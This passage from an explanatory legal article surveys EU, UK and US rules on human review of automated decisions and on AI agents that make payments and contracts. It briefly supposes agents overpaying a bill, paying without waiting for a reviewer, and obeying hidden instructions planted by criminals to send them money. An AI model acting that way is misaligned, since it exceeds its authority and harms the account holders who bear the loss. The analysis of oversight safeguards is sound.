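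A handler may agree with most proposals because most are right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the review is a formality. Better evidence is whether the handler opened the photographs of the leak, could ask for a plumber's report, and has ever overturned a proposal. The handler also needs the authority to disagree in practice. A court might doubt that they had it if their bonus fell with every denial they overturned.

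The company must be able to show that it complied, so the history in the pending record is legal evidence as well as an audit trail. In a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. An insurer that relies on an exception therefore also needs a usable record of what the software did.

Article 22 doesn't always require a hold. For example, if a customer has explicitly consented to automated decisions, the insurer can send the denial first and provide human review on request. The hold matters most to an insurer that can't rely on an exception, because Article 22 doesn't apply if a person genuinely reviews the decision before the denial is sent.

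### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026. The Act generally lets a company make significant decisions by software alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

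Much of the old restriction still applies to health and other sensitive data. To automate a decision that uses such data, a company needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. A British insurer therefore has more freedom to automate the denial of a water-damage claim than the denial of a medical one.

A decision is solely automated under the Act if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance.

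The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the automated-decision rules if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An "approve" button would probably meet that test. Since Parliament chose different words for companies, a button alone is unlikely to be enough for an insurer.

The British approach favours acting first and correcting mistakes later, but the household has to ask for the correction. If only about 5% of people appeal, as Cigna once estimated for its own denials, a right to human review afterwards will leave most mistakes uncorrected.

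### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the provision covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their suppliers must enable the people who oversee them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

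- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected results
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human confirmation before action for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify the match, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Other systems need oversight that fits their risk and autonomy. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans could perhaps comply by monitoring the refusals and reversing bad ones. But monitoring can't prevent permanent harm that happens within seconds of an action, so a hold may be the only practical way to comply in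 those cases.

Recital 73, one of the Act's introductory notes, supports controls outside the model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital calls for built-in limits, where appropriate, that the system itself cannot override. A commit check that the AI system can't reach fits this description, but an instruction in its prompt to wait for approval does not.

The high-risk list leaves out many financial actions. It includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless the AI is used to detect fraud, and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude home insurance from the insurance entry, along with software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid. On that reading, Article 14 covers neither the $48,200 payment nor the water-damage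 denial. A separate entry covers decisions on public benefits, including healthcare.

A company can't take a system off the high-risk list just by adding a human reviewer. In one example from the Commission's draft, software rates the backgrounds of job applicants. A person formally reviews the ratings, but the ratings heavily influence who advances, so the system remains high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and it isn't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

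None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Arthur Cox lists 2 August 2026 as the original start date for uses such as credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use on its start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years if it makes no significant changes to the system's design.

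### European payments and the exact amount

European payment law comes closer to requiring confirmation of each action. For most online payments, the bank must authenticate the customer with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. Under the Commission's 2018 authentication rules, the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees.

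This rule, called dynamic linking, is the legal equivalent of a commit check. Neither protects a customer who approves a payment to a fraudster's account.

An AI agent with a monthly budget doesn't fit the rule well, because a budget names neither a payee nor an exact amount. A payment firm could use the exemptions for small payments and trusted payees, or have the seller collect the money under a mandate that the customer authenticated once. If that mandate didn't state the exact amount and the seller takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund.

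Businesses have weaker protection. They can agree with their bank to give up some of these rights, and regulators can exempt secure corporate payment systems from the authentication rules.

### US transfers and shared passwords

In the US, liability for a loss depends heavily on who had permission to use the account. Regulation E, which covers consumers' electronic transfers, limits the customer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it. This holds even if that person exceeds the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

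Suppose a customer gives an AI agent a banking password to pay a $120 electricity bill, and the agent pays $1,200. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so the agent doesn't qualify. The bank could argue that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent was a tool and the customer made the transfer. If either argument succeeded, the bank would owe the customer nothing under the rules on unauthorised transfers.

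The customer has a better case if a criminal planted hidden instructions that made the agent send the criminal money, because the criminal never had permission to use the account. The regulation predates such agents and doesn't settle the question. Since the customer's protection can depend on whether they notify the bank, the agent's off switch should also help them do so.

The manufacturer's payment comes under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that US states have adopted, because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Article 4A lets a bank and a company agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally counts as the company's own, even if nobody there authorised it. The company can avoid the loss by proving that the breach didn't come through its own staff, systems or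 information.

If the AI system holds the manufacturer's bank login and pays without waiting for the reviewer, the bank has still followed its procedure, because the approval step exists only in the manufacturer's own software. The manufacturer is better protected if its agreement with the bank requires two people to authorise each payment. A bank that then pays on one authorisation hasn't followed the procedure, and it would generally have to return money that nobody at the manufacturer had authorised it to send.

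In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth*, a 2014 appeals court decision, a Missouri company had declined its bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer. Fraudsters then used an employee's login to send $440,000 abroad, and the company bore the loss. A manufacturer that turns down dual authorisation so that its AI system can pay alone could also have to bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer.

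### Contracts with electronic agents

An AI system can also commit its owner to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's courts likewise held the parties to trades their programs had made.

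Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistaken transactions. Suppose a customer wants one coffee machine from an online shop's AI system but types 11. The customer can undo the order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the machines, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

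If the shop adds a screen that reads "11 coffee machines, $1,980. Confirm or change?", the customer has a chance to correct the order and therefore loses the right. The screen helps careful customers avoid the mistake, and it protects the shop if a customer confirms the order without checking it.

The right covers errors that an individual makes. If the customer's AI agent orders 11 machines by mistake, Section 10 may not help, because the agent made the error. The customer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is harder to use unless the shop had reason to know of the error. Section 10 also doesn't help a shop whose AI system offers the machine for $18. The shop can protect itself by stating in its terms that an order is only an offer until the shop confirms it. The shop can then refuse a held order, because no contract exists yet.

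### Agents with wallets

In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay sellers but requires the user to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) predicts that this safeguard won't last and argues that it shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a quicker way to check out. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and runs a company called Integria AI.

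There is a gap in the law when an AI agent can make purchases without the user approving each one. In Wagman's example, a user asks for a family holiday for up to $5,000, and the agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending and the sellers delivered what the agent ordered, so rules on unauthorised payments and undelivered goods don't clearly determine who should bear the loss.

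*AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports, from an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, that software has no legal personhood in the US, so a court has to attribute the loss to a user, a developer, a platform or another legal person. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, but this rule doesn't settle which of them pays.

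Payment firms have concentrated on proving what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's request and approval in cryptographically signed mandates. Wagman points out that a signature can't show that the agent understood the request. A signed mandate might weaken the user's position, since the bank could produce it as proof that the user authorised the payment. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the seller and preserve existing rights to dispute card payments.

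Consumer advocates want companies to bear more of the loss. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, has long pressed for banks to cover transfers that fraudsters trick customers into making. The same reasoning would support reimbursing a user whose agent is tricked. Banks object that they would be paying for decisions they didn't make, and that customers could become careless. That objection is weaker when the agent's developer is at fault, because the developer designed the agent's checks.

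Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold the people and companies behind AI to objective standards such as reasonable care, because software has no intentions to judge. Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and cites the card industry's rule that shifted some fraud losses to whichever party hadn't adopted chip technology. In the holiday case, that party would probably be the agent's provider, which could have required confirmation for anything nonrefundable. But Wagman doubts that the industry will voluntarily agree on such a rule, since each firm would prefer the loss to fall on another.

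Under a test like this, approving each purchase moves the loss towards the user, who had the last chance to stop it. That seems fair if the screen showed the wrong dates, but much less fair if it showed only the airline and the price.

### The invoice and the claim denial

| Action | If the AI system acts alone | If a person genuinely decides |
|---|---|---|
| $48,200 payment: manufacturer and its US bank | The manufacturer normally bears the loss | The same |
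| $48,200 payment: manufacturer and supplier | The manufacturer normally still owes the supplier | The same, but evidence of careful checks helps its case |
| Water-damage denial in the EU | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Outside Article 22 |
| Water-damage denial in the UK | Lawful with the required safeguards | Outside the rules on solely automated decisions |

The bank can usually rely on the account number in the payment order, even if the name belongs to someone else, as long as it doesn't know about the mismatch. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name and number and warn the payer if they don't match. Businesses can opt out for batches of payments, but a company that does so to save time loses a useful check. The manufacturer's payment service should treat a warning as a reason to hold the payment. British banks must reimburse many victims of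 this type of fraud up to £85,000, but the rule covers only consumers, small charities and very small businesses, so the manufacturer is probably too large to qualify.

The supplier can normally still demand its $48,200, because the manufacturer paid someone else. The manufacturer has a better argument if the fraudster got in through the supplier's poorly protected email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a US appeals court sent a similar dispute between two car dealers back for a trial on whether each had taken ordinary care. In such a trial, a pending record showing what the reviewer checked would be valuable evidence, though a record showing a four-second approval would help the supplier.

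In the EU, the insurer's safest course is to hold the denial for a handler who has the file, the time and the authority to disagree. A British insurer can send the denial automatically, but the letter should explain how to reach a person who can change the result. The US has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. State insurance laws commonly treat refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation as an unfair practice, so an insurer that relies only on the AI system's classification of the leak could be breaking those laws even if a handler signed the letter.

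The law can be stricter for health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, and has barred insurers from leaving that decision to AI. An insurer there must build its software to hold those claims for a professional's decision, but can still let the software approve other claims.
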